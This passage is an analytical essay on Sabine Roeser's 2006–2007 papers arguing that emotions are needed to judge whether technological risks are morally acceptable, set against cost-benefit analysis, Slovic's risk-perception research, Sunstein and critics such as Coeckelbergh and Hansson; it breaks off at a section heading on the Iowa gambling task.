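# Sabine Roeser's early papers on emotion and the moral acceptability of risk (2006–2007)

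## Cost-benefit analysis and the distrust of emotion in judging risk

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, argued in three papers of 2006 and 2007 that knowing the size of a technological risk is not enough to judge whether it is right to impose it, and that emotions such as indignation and compassion are a source of the moral knowledge this judgement requires. Most risk research of the time supported the opposite view. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser (2007) described an agreement among psychologists, sociologists and decision researchers that intuitive judgement is a bad guide to risk. She accepted this for the size of a risk but denied that it extends to moral acceptability, meaning whether it is right to impose or allow the risk, which is also different from whether people in fact put up with it.

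Risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of an unwanted effect multiplied by the size of that effect. They most often measure size in deaths, so the risk of an activity is the number of deaths expected from it per year.

Suppose that quarrying in some country kills 10 people every year, while a chemical plant there kills nobody in a normal year but has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that would kill 10,000. The plant's risk is 1/1,000 × 10,000, or 10 expected deaths a year, the same as the quarries. Over a century the quarries kill 1,000 people, a few at a time. The plant most likely kills no one, since the chance of a hundred years without an accident is 0.999 to the hundredth power, about 90 per cent. In the remaining cases, at least one accident kills 10,000 people. The two risks are still equal in the technical sense, because taking an average removes the difference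 between a steady loss and a rare enormous one.

Cost-benefit analysis uses such figures to choose between options. An analyst estimates the costs and benefits of each option, weights uncertain outcomes by their probability, converts the results into money as far as possible, and picks the option whose expected benefits most exceed its expected costs, summed over everyone. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that a second containment wall would halve the plant's chance of disaster for 20 million euros a year, preventing 5 expected deaths a year. If the analyst values preventing each death at 5 million euros, the wall brings 25 million in annual benefits and is worth building. Safety rails that halved the deaths in the quarries at the same price would rank equally with the wall, and they would rank higher if they cost a million less. The result does not depend on who would die, whether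 they agreed to the danger, or who gets the plant's products.

In a later handbook chapter, *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), Roeser compares cost-benefit analysis to utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should bring about the greatest total benefit. She uses the term "technocratic approach" for basing risk policy on quantitative methods alone.

### What people mean by "risk"

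From the 1970s, psychologists studied what people without training in risk analysis believe about danger. Paul Slovic and his collaborators at Decision Research, a research group in Eugene, Oregon, did much of this work. They began with factual questions. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They asked which cause in each pair was more likely in the United States, and how many times more likely. Respondents could generally pick the right cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. Below that ratio they often chose wrongly, and even above it they made some large mistakes. Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only a fifth of the students chose it. The students also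 thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

In another experiment, people estimated the yearly death tolls of various causes after learning the true toll of one as a reference point. Those told that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year estimated, on average, 379 deaths from botulism and 25,900 from heart disease. The true figures were about 2 and 738,000. In general, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones.

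Slovic's group suspected the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reported a comparison of people's frequency estimates with coverage in two newspapers on opposite coasts. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. With the true frequencies held constant, people's estimates still correlated at .89 and .85 with the number of deaths each paper reported. The researchers cautioned that newspapers may distort what people believe, but that editors may also print what readers already care about.

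The picture of public ignorance became more complicated when the same researchers asked about risk instead of deaths. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had students, League members, members of the Active Club (a service organisation) and a group of experts rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others to it, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky. The researchers had technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings correlated so strongly with these estimates (.92) that the researchers inferred that experts treated "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing. Lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates, between .50 and .62. Students and League members rated nuclear power the riskiest item. The experts ranked it far lower, and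 rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the public did.

All the groups also scored the 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether they dread it. The groups largely agreed on these scores. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on every quality, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, did much better. The experts' risk ratings bore no relation to any of the nine qualities. But the researchers could predict the risk ratings of students and League members almost perfectly from four things: how much people dreaded the hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and their own guesses at the deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

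Slovic concluded that the public had a different and in some ways better conception of risk. Roeser opens her 2007 paper with his statement that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions". The group's lists of relevant qualities later grew to 18, by the count in Roeser's 2012 chapter, and included a fair distribution of risks and benefits and the availability of alternatives.

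In that chapter, Roeser writes that laypeople's estimates of annual deaths came close to those of experts, but that the two groups diverged when asked about risk, so laypeople must have more in mind than deaths. Her point about risk holds, but she overstates the accuracy of the death estimates. Slovic and colleagues called them "moderately accurate in a global sense" but immediately went on to describe serious misjudgements. Lichtenstein and colleagues found correlations of around .9 between average estimates and true frequencies, but warned that these "do not indicate substantial accuracy". The causes on their list ranged from no deaths a year to well over a million, so knowing broad differences, such as that cancer kills more people than botulism, is enough to produce a high correlation.

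The argument still stands after this correction, since people's estimates of deaths, accurate or not, did not fully account for their risk ratings, and dread added something. But it is weaker than Roeser's summary suggests. Three of the four predictors are beliefs about how many people a hazard kills or how surely it kills them, and such beliefs can be false. When respondents imagined a disastrous year for nuclear power, almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths and more than a quarter expected 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. Some of what looks like a richer conception of risk may therefore be a different estimate of the worst case. Dread is also not obviously a moral consideration in the way that consent and fairness are, and those two,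 though on Slovic's lists, did not drive the predictions in *Rating the Risks*.

The experts' numbers were also fallible estimates. A review committee found in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error, though the committee could not determine by how much. Slovic and colleagues also describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation gave way. Each engineer gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

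### The case for calculation

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, reviewed Slovic's collected papers and drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) begins with the US Environmental Protection Agency's comparison, made in the late 1980s, of public and expert rankings of health risks. The public's greatest worries included nuclear accidents, reactor waste, hazardous waste dumps and factories that pollute rivers, none of which the agency's experts ranked high. The experts did give a high ranking to indoor air pollution and indoor radon, which were at the very bottom of the public's list. The agency noticed, with some concern, that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list rather than its own.

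Sunstein thinks lives are at stake, because money spent on a small danger that frightens people cannot be spent on a large one that bores them. He traces the misdirected spending to ordinary habits of thought and to the way beliefs spread. Few people know at first hand whether a waste site is dangerous, so they go by what others seem to think. Each person who comes to believe in the danger gives the next one more reason to believe in it, and a vivid incident speeds up the process. Some people keep their doubts to themselves to avoid seeming callous. Lawmakers, who depend on their reputations, may then vote for controls on risks that they know to be low. Sunstein thinks a process of this kind helped to produce the Superfund statute, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Indifference to a serious risk can also spread from person to person in the same way.

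In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein argues that cost-benefit analysis is better defended on psychological grounds, as a way to correct mistakes in how people judge risk, than on the usual economic ground that it prevents inefficiency. The benefits of a regulation are often "on screen" while its costs are out of sight, and the analysis requires both to be written down. People also look at one hazard in isolation, and a common unit makes them compare it with others. They overlook the side effects of an intervention, such as deaths from the coal that a country burns when it closes its nuclear reactors, which a full tally of consequences has to include. Sunstein lists intense emotional reactions as one problem among several. In later work he gave them more prominence under the name "probability neglect", the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely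 it is.

Sunstein calls his own position "technocratic", though it is less extreme than the label may suggest. He says a good technocrat admits that science leaves gaps and that facts alone do not settle what to do. He grants that Slovic is clearly right in some ways, since people do object more to involuntary risks and will pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden death. He notes without protest that the Environmental Protection Agency, in one of its calculations on arsenic in drinking water, raised the value of the risk by 7 per cent because the exposure was involuntary and beyond people's control. But he thinks ideas like dread and control have not been analysed enough. He also holds that experts are generally right where they differ from ordinary people, and that what matters most of the time is "actual risk, not perceived risk".

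The opposing view, which Sunstein calls populist, is best stated in a footnote to his own review. At the Senate hearing on Stephen Breyer's nomination to the Supreme Court in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden said that Americans know perfectly well that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactions do, and fear the reactor more anyway. He thought it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. If Biden was right about what people know, correcting their figures will not remove the disagreement. The studies of death estimates support Sunstein where people have the numbers wrong, but his evidence is much weaker against someone who has the numbers right and still objects.

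### Emotion as the error-prone system

Much of this distrust rested on dual process theory, a general theory of the mind developed by Seymour Epstein, Steven Sloman, Keith Stanovich and Richard West, among others. The theory holds that people understand the world through two systems. System 1 is fast, intuitive and emotional, and evolved earlier. System 2 is slow and analytical, and takes effort. On this view, System 1 relies on rules of thumb that work for everyday life but lead to systematic mistakes, so reliable knowledge requires System 2. Slovic and Peters (2006), in *Risk perception and affect*, apply the division to danger. They distinguish "risk as feelings", an instinctive reaction, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and scientific deliberation. They call reliance on these feelings the affect heuristic, by which people judge how risky or beneficial a thing is by how good or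 bad it feels.

Some writers extended the theory from facts to morals. As Roeser recounts, the neuroscientist Joshua Greene found that people who make utilitarian judgements rely on parts of the brain associated with reasoning, while those who make deontological judgements, which put respect for persons before the total benefit, rely on parts associated with emotion. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer inferred that utilitarian judgements are superior because reasoning is a better source of judgement than emotion. Cost-benefit analysis closely resembles utilitarianism, so if they are right, it is the better guide to right and wrong as well as to the numbers. But their inference assumes that emotion misleads people about morality, and mistakes about botulism and heart disease do not show that.

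### Milder views

Some people who shared this picture of emotion did not want to keep emotion out of policy. Roeser's chapter mentions three positions that don't go as far as Sunstein's, and the invented plant can illustrate them. Suppose the people living beside it are afraid of it and angry that all its products go to a distant city.

Slovic would treat the neighbours' anger as information. He and his colleagues hold that feelings show what people value, so the anger may reveal that the neighbours care about who bears the danger and who gets the benefit. He also holds that analysis should correct judgements of risk based on feeling, so the neighbours would have to consider the figure of 1 in 1,000 as well.

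George Loewenstein and his co-authors (2001) appeal to democracy. The neighbours are citizens, and a government has a duty to respect its citizens' feelings. On this view, the neighbours' fear matters because they are the ones who feel it, and it would matter just as much if it were based on a rumour. Sunstein's populists reason similarly when they say that law should respond to what people actually fear.

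The third position, which Roeser finds in a Dutch report by De Hollander and Hanemaaijer (2003), is that a government should heed the neighbours' emotions out of prudence, because ignoring them would lose their support for the plant. This protects the neighbours only as long as they can make enough trouble. If an advertising campaign would calm them for less money than a second containment wall, the government no longer has this reason to heed them.

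Only Slovic's position allows that the neighbours might be right about something the analyst has missed, and his own research had made that position harder to maintain. In his early surveys, he credited laypeople with a broader understanding of risk than experts had. In later ones, he found that feelings, especially dread, strongly influence lay judgements. Roeser calls this a puzzle because, if emotion is irrational, its influence casts doubt on the understanding Slovic had credited to laypeople. Sunstein in effect denies that they have this understanding, while Roeser questions whether emotion is irrational.

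## What Roeser argued in 2006 and 2007

Roeser had a theory of moral knowledge before she turned to risk. She received her doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam in 2002 with a thesis called *Ethical Intuitions and Emotions*. While writing it, she spent the autumn of 2000 at the University of Reading. According to TU Delft's *Prof.dr. S. (Sabine) Roeser*, she worked there under Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher known for denying that moral judgement depends on general principles.

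A grant from the Dutch research council funded Roeser's work on risk. *Sabine Roeser*, a profile by 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, gives the grant's dates as April 2005 through July 2009. Psychologists had already established that people use emotions when they judge risks. According to the project description, 4TU.Ethics' *Emotions & Technological Risks*, Roeser's main question was whether people need emotions to judge if a risk is morally acceptable. She thought the answer would determine whether engineers and policy makers should take the public's emotions seriously.

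On 3 and 4 May 2007 Roeser held a conference in Delft on "Moral Emotions about Risky Technologies". It led to a book, *Emotions and Risky Technologies*, whose contributors included Sunstein and Slovic. In her introduction, Roeser (2010) wrote that there had still been "almost no philosophical research on this topic".

### The three papers

*A Particularist Epistemology: "Affectual Intuitionism"*, published in the philosophy journal Acta Analytica in 2006, is about moral knowledge in general. Roeser's position, reflected in the title, is that moral knowledge starts from particular cases and that emotions play a part in it.

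*The Role of Emotions in Judging the Moral Acceptability of Risks* (2006) appeared in Safety Science. Its central claim is that emotions are "an indispensable normative guide" in judging whether technological risks are acceptable. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Twente who disagrees with this claim, quotes it in *Risk Emotions and Risk Judgments* (2010).

Nuclear power was one of the paper's examples. In Roeser's 2010 account, experts assure laypeople that a meltdown is extremely improbable, but laypeople think of Chernobyl, which was also extremely improbable and happened anyway. She concludes that defenders of nuclear energy should spend less effort on the odds and more on explaining why a meltdown in a modern reactor would not do the same damage. She adds that a very low probability matters less when the possible harm is vast and there are other ways to get the benefit,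 and she thinks sustainable energy sources are one such way.

The Chernobyl example is weaker than the point about alternatives. One accident does not prove that the estimated odds were wrong, since improbable things sometimes happen. How much damage a modern reactor could do is a question about the size of the risk, which better engineering data could answer. Reactor studies will not settle the moral question of whether to accept even a tiny chance of such damage when a safer source of power exists.

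In the introduction to *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser (2007) points to an ambiguity in judgements about risk. Someone who says that a chemical plant is too risky may mean that an accident is more likely or more deadly than the owners admit. Or they may accept the owners' figures and mean that it is wrong to expose the neighbours to such a danger. Statistics can refute only the first claim. Roeser says that intuitions may be "inevitable and legitimate" in judgements of the second kind.

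### The argument step by step

Put together, and filled out from her restatements of 2010 and 2012, the papers yield this argument:

1. A judgement about a risk may concern its size or its moral acceptability.
2. Intuition is a bad guide to the size of a risk.
3. The acceptability of a risk depends partly on justice, fairness and autonomy, and calculating expected costs and benefits does not capture these.
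4. People grasp such matters through ethical intuitions about particular cases.
5. Those intuitions involve emotions.
6. So people need emotions to judge whether a risk is morally acceptable.

Roeser's argument depends mostly on what she says about intuition and emotion. Her concession about the size of risks preempts an objection but does not support her conclusion. Without it, a reader who knows that students overestimate deaths from tornadoes might dismiss everything else the students feel about danger. Others also claim that calculation leaves out fairness and autonomy, and many people who distrust emotion would accept this, since they could put fairness on a checklist and go through it calmly.

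The fifth step also depends on what "involve" means. Sitting an exam involves nerves for most people, but they don't need to be nervous to pass. If emotions only accompany ethical intuitions in this way, the conclusion does not follow. Roeser needs the stronger claim that the emotion is part of how a person comes to see that something is unfair.

Roeser describes how calculation and emotion fit together in *‘The right to lead a flourishing life’*, an interview with Delta, the Delft university newspaper. People first have to decide what counts as an unwanted effect, such as the death of innocent people. She calls this a moral issue that requires emotions. Then they collect the numbers, for instance how many nuclear plants have had meltdowns, and emotions should play no part in this step. Finally, they judge whether the technology is worth its dangers, and this judgement should rest "at least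 partially" on emotion.

On this description, measuring the size of a risk involves moral judgement. An analyst who counts only deaths has decided to leave out the people whom an accident would make ill or drive from their homes. In 2010 Roeser similarly objected that technocratic methods already contain assumptions about which consequences matter. Her distinction still holds, because once people agree on what to count, the number is a matter of fact. But deciding what to count requires some of the judgement that she assigns to acceptability.

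### The quarries and the plant

Suppose the people who die in the quarries in the earlier example are workers who knew the danger when they took the job, while the chemical plant's neighbours had no say and get none of its products. The calculation still gives 10 expected deaths a year for both.

Roeser argues that different emotions can reveal different morally relevant features of a technology, an account she attributed in 2010 to her Safety Science paper. Sympathy helps people see how a technology distributes risks and benefits. A visitor who feels for a plant's neighbours, for example, may notice that they bear the danger while a distant city gets the benefits. Indignation can show that someone has violated people's autonomy by imposing a risk on them against their will. Fear and worry can indicate a threat to well-being, and enthusiasm can indicate that a technology will benefit people.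 An engineer's delight in the plant therefore deserves consideration along with the neighbours' anger, and Roeser's theory has no built-in bias against technology.

Roeser gives another reason to rank the plant as worse, which she restates in her 2012 chapter and traces to both the Safety Science paper and the 2007 paper. A chronic risk, such as that of traffic accidents, leaves people opportunities to improve matters. A catastrophe such as a meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun, and it can harm people for generations. So a catastrophic risk can be morally worse than a chronic one even if the expected harm is about the same.

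The quarry owners can learn from each year's accidents. If they cut the death toll by 5 per cent every year, about 200 people will die over a century instead of 1,000. The plant's owners may have no serious accident to learn from until one kills 10,000 people.

A cost-benefit analyst could include much of this in the calculation. If the quarries are going to become safer, their expected deaths over the century are about 200, so the two risks were never equal. The analyst should also have counted the harm to later generations. The plant's engineers can make it safer before any disaster by studying small failures or building the second containment wall. After these adjustments, the remaining claim is that an equal expected loss is worse when it would come all at once and nobody could halt or repair it. This is a moral claim that the figures cannot settle, and Roeser states it cautiously, saying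 that a catastrophic risk *can* be worse.

### Affectual intuitionism

Ethical intuitionists hold that people know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. If every moral judgement needed another one to support it, the search for support would never end. In an interview with Delta, Roeser said of the conviction that all people have equal worth, which she thinks needs no such support, "I can't prove it to you, but it's just so obvious."

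Roeser draws on Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher of common sense. In his endorsement of her 2011 book, *Moral Emotions and Intuitions*, the intuitionist Robert Audi remarked on how often she does so. Reid compared the moral sense to eyesight. He thought that people see that an act is wrong about as directly as they see that a wall is white, and that in both cases they have to trust the faculty before they can prove anything with it. He also held that emotions include judgement. As Roeser summarised his view in 2012, a person first has a cognition, a feeling follows, and the two together make up the emotion.

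From Dancy she takes the idea that moral knowledge need not be derived from general rules. Dancy, a particularist, holds that a consideration which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Consent to risk might work this way. A danger is usually more acceptable if people agreed to it. But if a company finds workers for a deadly job by looking for families who would otherwise go hungry, their agreement may be part of what is wrong. The rule "voluntary risks are more acceptable" would give the wrong answer in that case, and a longer rule would probably have exceptions too.

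Roeser accepts Dancy's case against principles. In *Particular Intuitions and Emotions*, Roeser (2011) argues that a judgement about a particular case does not need support from a general one. But she thinks Dancy's view lacks an account of how people make such judgements. She argues that they make them by intuition, and that they need emotions in order to be sensitive enough to the context. In slides for a 2019 talk, she used the German word *Fingerspitzengefühl*, a feel in the fingertips, for this attention to context.

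Roeser claims that a person can know that a particular plant treats its neighbours unfairly without first having a theory of fairness. She does not claim that all moral knowledge concerns single cases, since her own conviction about equal worth is completely general.

An intuition in this sense is easy to confuse with a gut reaction. In *Intuitions, emotions and gut reactions in decisions about risks*, Roeser (2010) argues that ethical intuitions and emotions can result from reflection as well as give rise to it. She is objecting to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and to Joshua Greene, who had suggested that people base their moral judgements on gut feelings and then rationalise them.

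The reply rests on the intuitionist view that a judgement is intuitive if it does not depend on an inference, however long it takes. An inspector might spend three months reading the plant's permits and talking to the people who live beside it, and only then see that the arrangement is unfair. That work put her in a position to see the unfairness, but she need not have deduced it from a premise. Dual process theory has no obvious place for her judgement, which is intuitive but slow. If Roeser is right, people can judge slowly and carefully while still relying on intuition and emotion.

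### Guilt as a feeling and a judgement

Roeser's argument requires emotions to be more than sensations, because a sensation such as a stomach ache does not present anything as right or wrong. Many philosophers of the time defended cognitive theories, on which an emotion is or contains a judgement of value. In Roeser's version, an emotion also includes a feeling. Her 2012 restatement uses the example of guilt, which she says involves believing that one did something wrong and feeling pangs about it. A person who admits to having done wrong but feels no pangs does not, in her view, have genuine guilt.

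Roeser goes further than Reid, who put cognition before feeling. Other theorists, including Haidt, reverse the order. Roeser sides with those who hold that the two are inseparable, which gives her the strong sense of "involve" that her argument needs. If indignation at the plant contains the judgement that the plant wrongs its neighbours, a person who feels it is already making a moral judgement. This does not so easily show that moral judgements need emotions, since someone might make the same judgement and feel nothing. To show that, Roeser has to show that the unfeeling person is missing something.

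### Coeckelbergh's objection

Coeckelbergh presented a rival account of emotion at the Delft conference. In the abstract of his paper, *Risk Emotions and Risk Judgments* (2007), he criticises cognitive theories in general and does not mention Roeser. In his 2010 chapter of the same title, he applies the criticism to her.

Coeckelbergh mainly criticises the American philosopher Robert Solomon, who held that emotions are judgements and that people choose them much as they choose actions. On Solomon's view, I cannot be angry with you for stealing my car unless I believe that you have wronged me. Coeckelbergh thinks this leaves out what anger is like. It happens to people, often against their will, and they feel it in the body. Solomon later tried to account for this by speaking of "judgments of the body", but Coeckelbergh answers that such a wide use of "judgment" could cover anything.

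Coeckelbergh also rejects the opposite extreme, the view of the nineteenth-century psychologist William James that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. When a man sees a bear, for example, his body reacts, and his fear is his feeling of that reaction. Coeckelbergh objects that emotions would then be like warning lights on a dashboard, with no real connection to thinking about whether a technology is right.

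Coeckelbergh's own view borrows from the philosopher Angela Smith. He holds that an emotion can be rationally related to a person's beliefs and commitments, though it is not itself a judgement. He calls the emotion, beliefs and commitments together a judgemental constellation. Suppose a woman dreads nuclear power. She also believes that the technology could pass from power stations to weapons, is committed to peace, and cares about the people who will inherit the waste. Her dread makes sense given these beliefs and commitments. Another person's dread might connect with nothing else he believes or values. Coeckelbergh would not call even that dread irrational, because he thinks only the connections can be rational or irrational, not the emotion itself.

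Coeckelbergh grants that Roeser includes feeling in her account, which sets her apart from standard cognitivists. But he thinks she still comes too close to equating emotion with judgement, and so cannot explain how emotion blinds judgement. A man terrified of a nearby plant may understand its safety figures perfectly well and still be unable to think about them. If his terror is itself a judgement, it is hard to say what it has blinded. Coeckelbergh imagines Roeser replying that the man has failed to perceive a moral truth, but he thinks this understates the conflict between emotion and judgement.

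Roeser has better replies than the one Coeckelbergh gives her. People often hold conflicting judgements, and a vivid one can overpower a weaker one, so the neighbour's struggle does not prove that his terror contains no judgement. The passivity of emotion does not prove it either. People who see a downpour do not decide to believe that it is raining, and if Reid is right, intuitions come to people in much the same way. Coeckelbergh himself quotes with approval Peter Goldie's remark that people's thoughts, like their feelings, are not always under their control.

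Emotions that persist against a person's beliefs are harder for Roeser to explain. A driver who has killed a child through no fault of his own may know that he did nothing wrong and still feel terrible guilt. If guilt includes the belief that one did wrong, he must either believe a contradiction or not really feel guilt, and neither seems right. Coeckelbergh can simply say that the feeling is no longer connected to the rest of what the driver thinks.

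Roeser could answer by replacing the belief with an appearance. It seems to the driver that he did wrong, as a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. Solomon suggests something close to this in the foreword to Roeser's 2010 volume, where he explains the fear of flying by two levels of appraisal, one largely unconscious and bodily, the other deliberate. This change would also suit Roeser's comparison of emotion with perception. But something can seem true to a person who does not accept it, so indignation at the plant would no longer be a judgement that the plant is unjust. It would be evidence for that judgement, which the indignant person might still reject.

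Coeckelbergh also rejects the word "indispensable", because he thinks a person can reach the right verdict about a technology without emotion. In his view, emotion improves the judgement in other ways: the person is more likely to act on it, lives in greater harmony with it, and defends it more convincingly. His practical recommendations are similar to Roeser's, since he too wants experts to take laypeople's emotions seriously and look for the reasons behind them.

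But in the 2010 introduction, Roeser claims that people need emotions for "well-grounded insight" into whether a risk is acceptable. Someone could reach the right verdict without that insight, by guessing or by repeating what a wiser friend said. Coeckelbergh's point leaves open whether a person who had never felt sympathy or indignation could have worked out for themselves that the plant treats its neighbours unfairly. Roeser thinks they could not, and cites as evidence Antonio Damasio's studies of patients who lost their emotions through brain damage.

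## Whether emotions are needed to see what cost-benefit analysis leaves out

Philosophers before Roeser had used arguments to criticise cost-benefit analysis for ignoring consent and fairness. In her 2012 chapter, she cites two of them, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Sven Ove Hansson, for the point that acceptability involves more than numbers. If they could see this without relying on emotion, it takes a further argument to show that other people need emotions to see it.

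### Three critics of calculation

*Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) begins with American protests against waste sites and nuclear plants. Industry blamed the protests on ignorance and paranoia, while activists said that companies were imposing risks on people without their free, informed consent. Shrader-Frechette seeks a middle position. She grants that many people know little science, but denies that irrationality alone explains their aversion to risks that others impose on them. She criticises engineers such as Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple, who would judge different risks by a single rule, for example that any risk below a certain probability is insignificant. Such rules leave out ethical criteria, including how equitably a society distributes risks. She defends her position with arguments from the philosophy of science, where philosophers similarly dispute whether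 scientists can choose rationally between theories without universal rules.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. Or they can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas, so the calculation favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to the repairman and would infringe his rights.

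Hansson then assumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what can override it. A larger benefit to someone else is not enough, since that would let a factory enrich a whole country while its neighbours bore all the danger to health. But if every risky activity had to benefit each person it endangered, anyone could stop strangers from driving. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system in which people exchange risks. A woman may live near a factory whose product she never uses, and use the product of another factory that pollutes someone else's air. Even a system that benefits everyone might leave one class with most of the danger and hardly any of the gains, so Hansson allows people to impose a risk only within an equitable system that works to the advantage of the person at risk.

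Jonathan Wolff argues in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) that cost-benefit analysis also leaves out the cause of a hazard. Some house fires start because rodents gnaw through wires, some because an electrician was careless, and some because of arson. Under a standard analysis, money would go to whichever of safety checks, training or policing saved the most lives. But a society might want to stop the arsonists first, even if that saved fewer lives. Wolff concludes that analysts who record only the harm and its probability cannot describe what people care about.

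Wolff gives Roeser's opponents less support than Hansson does. He thinks the cause of a risk affects how much people want to reduce it only when that cause engages fear, blame or shame, so emotions are part of what he is describing. He takes no position on whether policy should follow these concerns. But he offers one reason for giving priority to preventing arson that doesn't depend on outrage. When arsonists are about, nobody can estimate the chance of a fire, and stopping them removes that uncertainty.

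### Where the premises come from

Roeser can reply that such arguments start from premises that someone first had to grasp through moral emotion. Hansson rejects several positions because they conflict with what he calls common moral intuition, and his gas leak example persuades only readers who already see that sending the repairman would wrong him. On Roeser's theory, seeing this involves an emotion, perhaps compassion for the repairman.

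Roeser is right that the argument has to start somewhere. Hansson has little more to say to a reader who replies that 0.9 deaths are better than 10. But a starting point can be intuitive without being emotional. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) treat the claim that moral judgement is intuitive and the claim that feelings drive it as separate challenges to older theories. Allman and Woodward (2008) point out in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* that there is not much agreement about what a moral intuition is. Traditional intuitionists thought that reason supplied moral intuitions, much as it supplies the axioms of mathematics.

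The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, because Roeser could credit any calmly reasoned conclusion about fairness to an earlier emotion, either the reasoner's or somebody else's. If it is enough that some people long ago felt indignant and worked out a principle, an analyst today could learn that principle from a book and apply it without feeling anything, as an engineer uses a theorem she could never have discovered. To rule that out, Roeser has to show that an analyst who knows only the principle will misjudge actual cases.

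### What "needed" could mean

The claim that people need emotions has three versions, which differ in strength. People might need emotions to acquire moral concepts, so that someone who had never felt wronged, or sorry for anyone, could use the word "unfair" only as a person blind from birth uses the word "red". They might need an emotion each time they judge a particular risk. Or emotions might merely help them notice what matters. For example, sympathy for an industrial plant's neighbours may prompt a visitor to ask who gets the plant's products, but a form that included this question could also prompt the visitor to consider it.

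Roeser has described the role of emotions in different ways. In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) call emotions "necessary" for grasping the ethical aspects of risk. A later chapter she co-wrote, *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, says only that ethical reflection on risk should also involve emotions. The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm doubted that abstract moral knowledge depends on emotion. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name, Roeser (2020) answered that she had argued for the "importance of emotions rather than necessity".

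In the same reply, however, Roeser still says that emotions are necessary for moral understanding and context-sensitive judgements, though people can reason abstractly about ethics without them. She thinks learning ethics from a book will probably not equip anyone to judge concrete cases. On this view, Hansson could have written his rule without emotion, but he would need emotions to tell whether a particular factory satisfied it.

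This claim is more plausible but harder to apply to risk policy, because regulators often decide about accidents that have not happened and victims nobody can name. Hayenhjelm raised this problem, and Roeser answered that emotions can and should play a role in thinking about complex and distant situations too. But the fact that emotions can play a role there does not show that regulators would fail without them.

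### Damasio's patients

Roeser relies on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work to support her claim about concrete cases. By her account, brain damage left his patients without emotions and unable to make concrete moral judgements. They scored as well on intelligence tests as before and still knew that people should not lie, steal or kill, but they had changed from pleasant people into rude and inconsiderate ones. If this is accurate, they kept the general rules but lost the ability to judge particular cases, as her theory predicts.

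She mistakenly locates the damage in the "amygdala in the prefrontal cortex", and her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine also refers to the amygdala. The amygdala lies deep in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The patients who made Damasio's work famous had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One of them, whom Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), had lost tissue there to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Both areas are involved in emotion, so the error does not by itself defeat her argument.

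The abilities Elliot kept are a bigger problem. After the operation he lost his savings in a bad business venture and went through two divorces. Yet he did well on a standard test of moral reasoning, which asks, for instance, whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. He could also think of many ways to handle a difficult social situation, though he said he still wouldn't know what to do. His trouble seems to have been more with choosing and acting than with judging a case described to him.

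Roeser could answer that a test question has already picked out the relevant facts, and that picking them out is what she thinks emotion does. This is a fair reply, but the patients would then be evidence that emotion helps people notice what matters in ordinary life, not that every judgement about a particular case requires it.

Elliot's case also cannot show whether people need emotions to acquire moral concepts, because he had acquired his before the damage. Patients injured in infancy are better evidence. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike patients injured as adults, these two also reasoned poorly about moral questions. This fits the idea that moral learning needs emotion, but there were only two patients, and early brain damage may interfere with learning from experience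 in other ways.

### The Iowa gambling task

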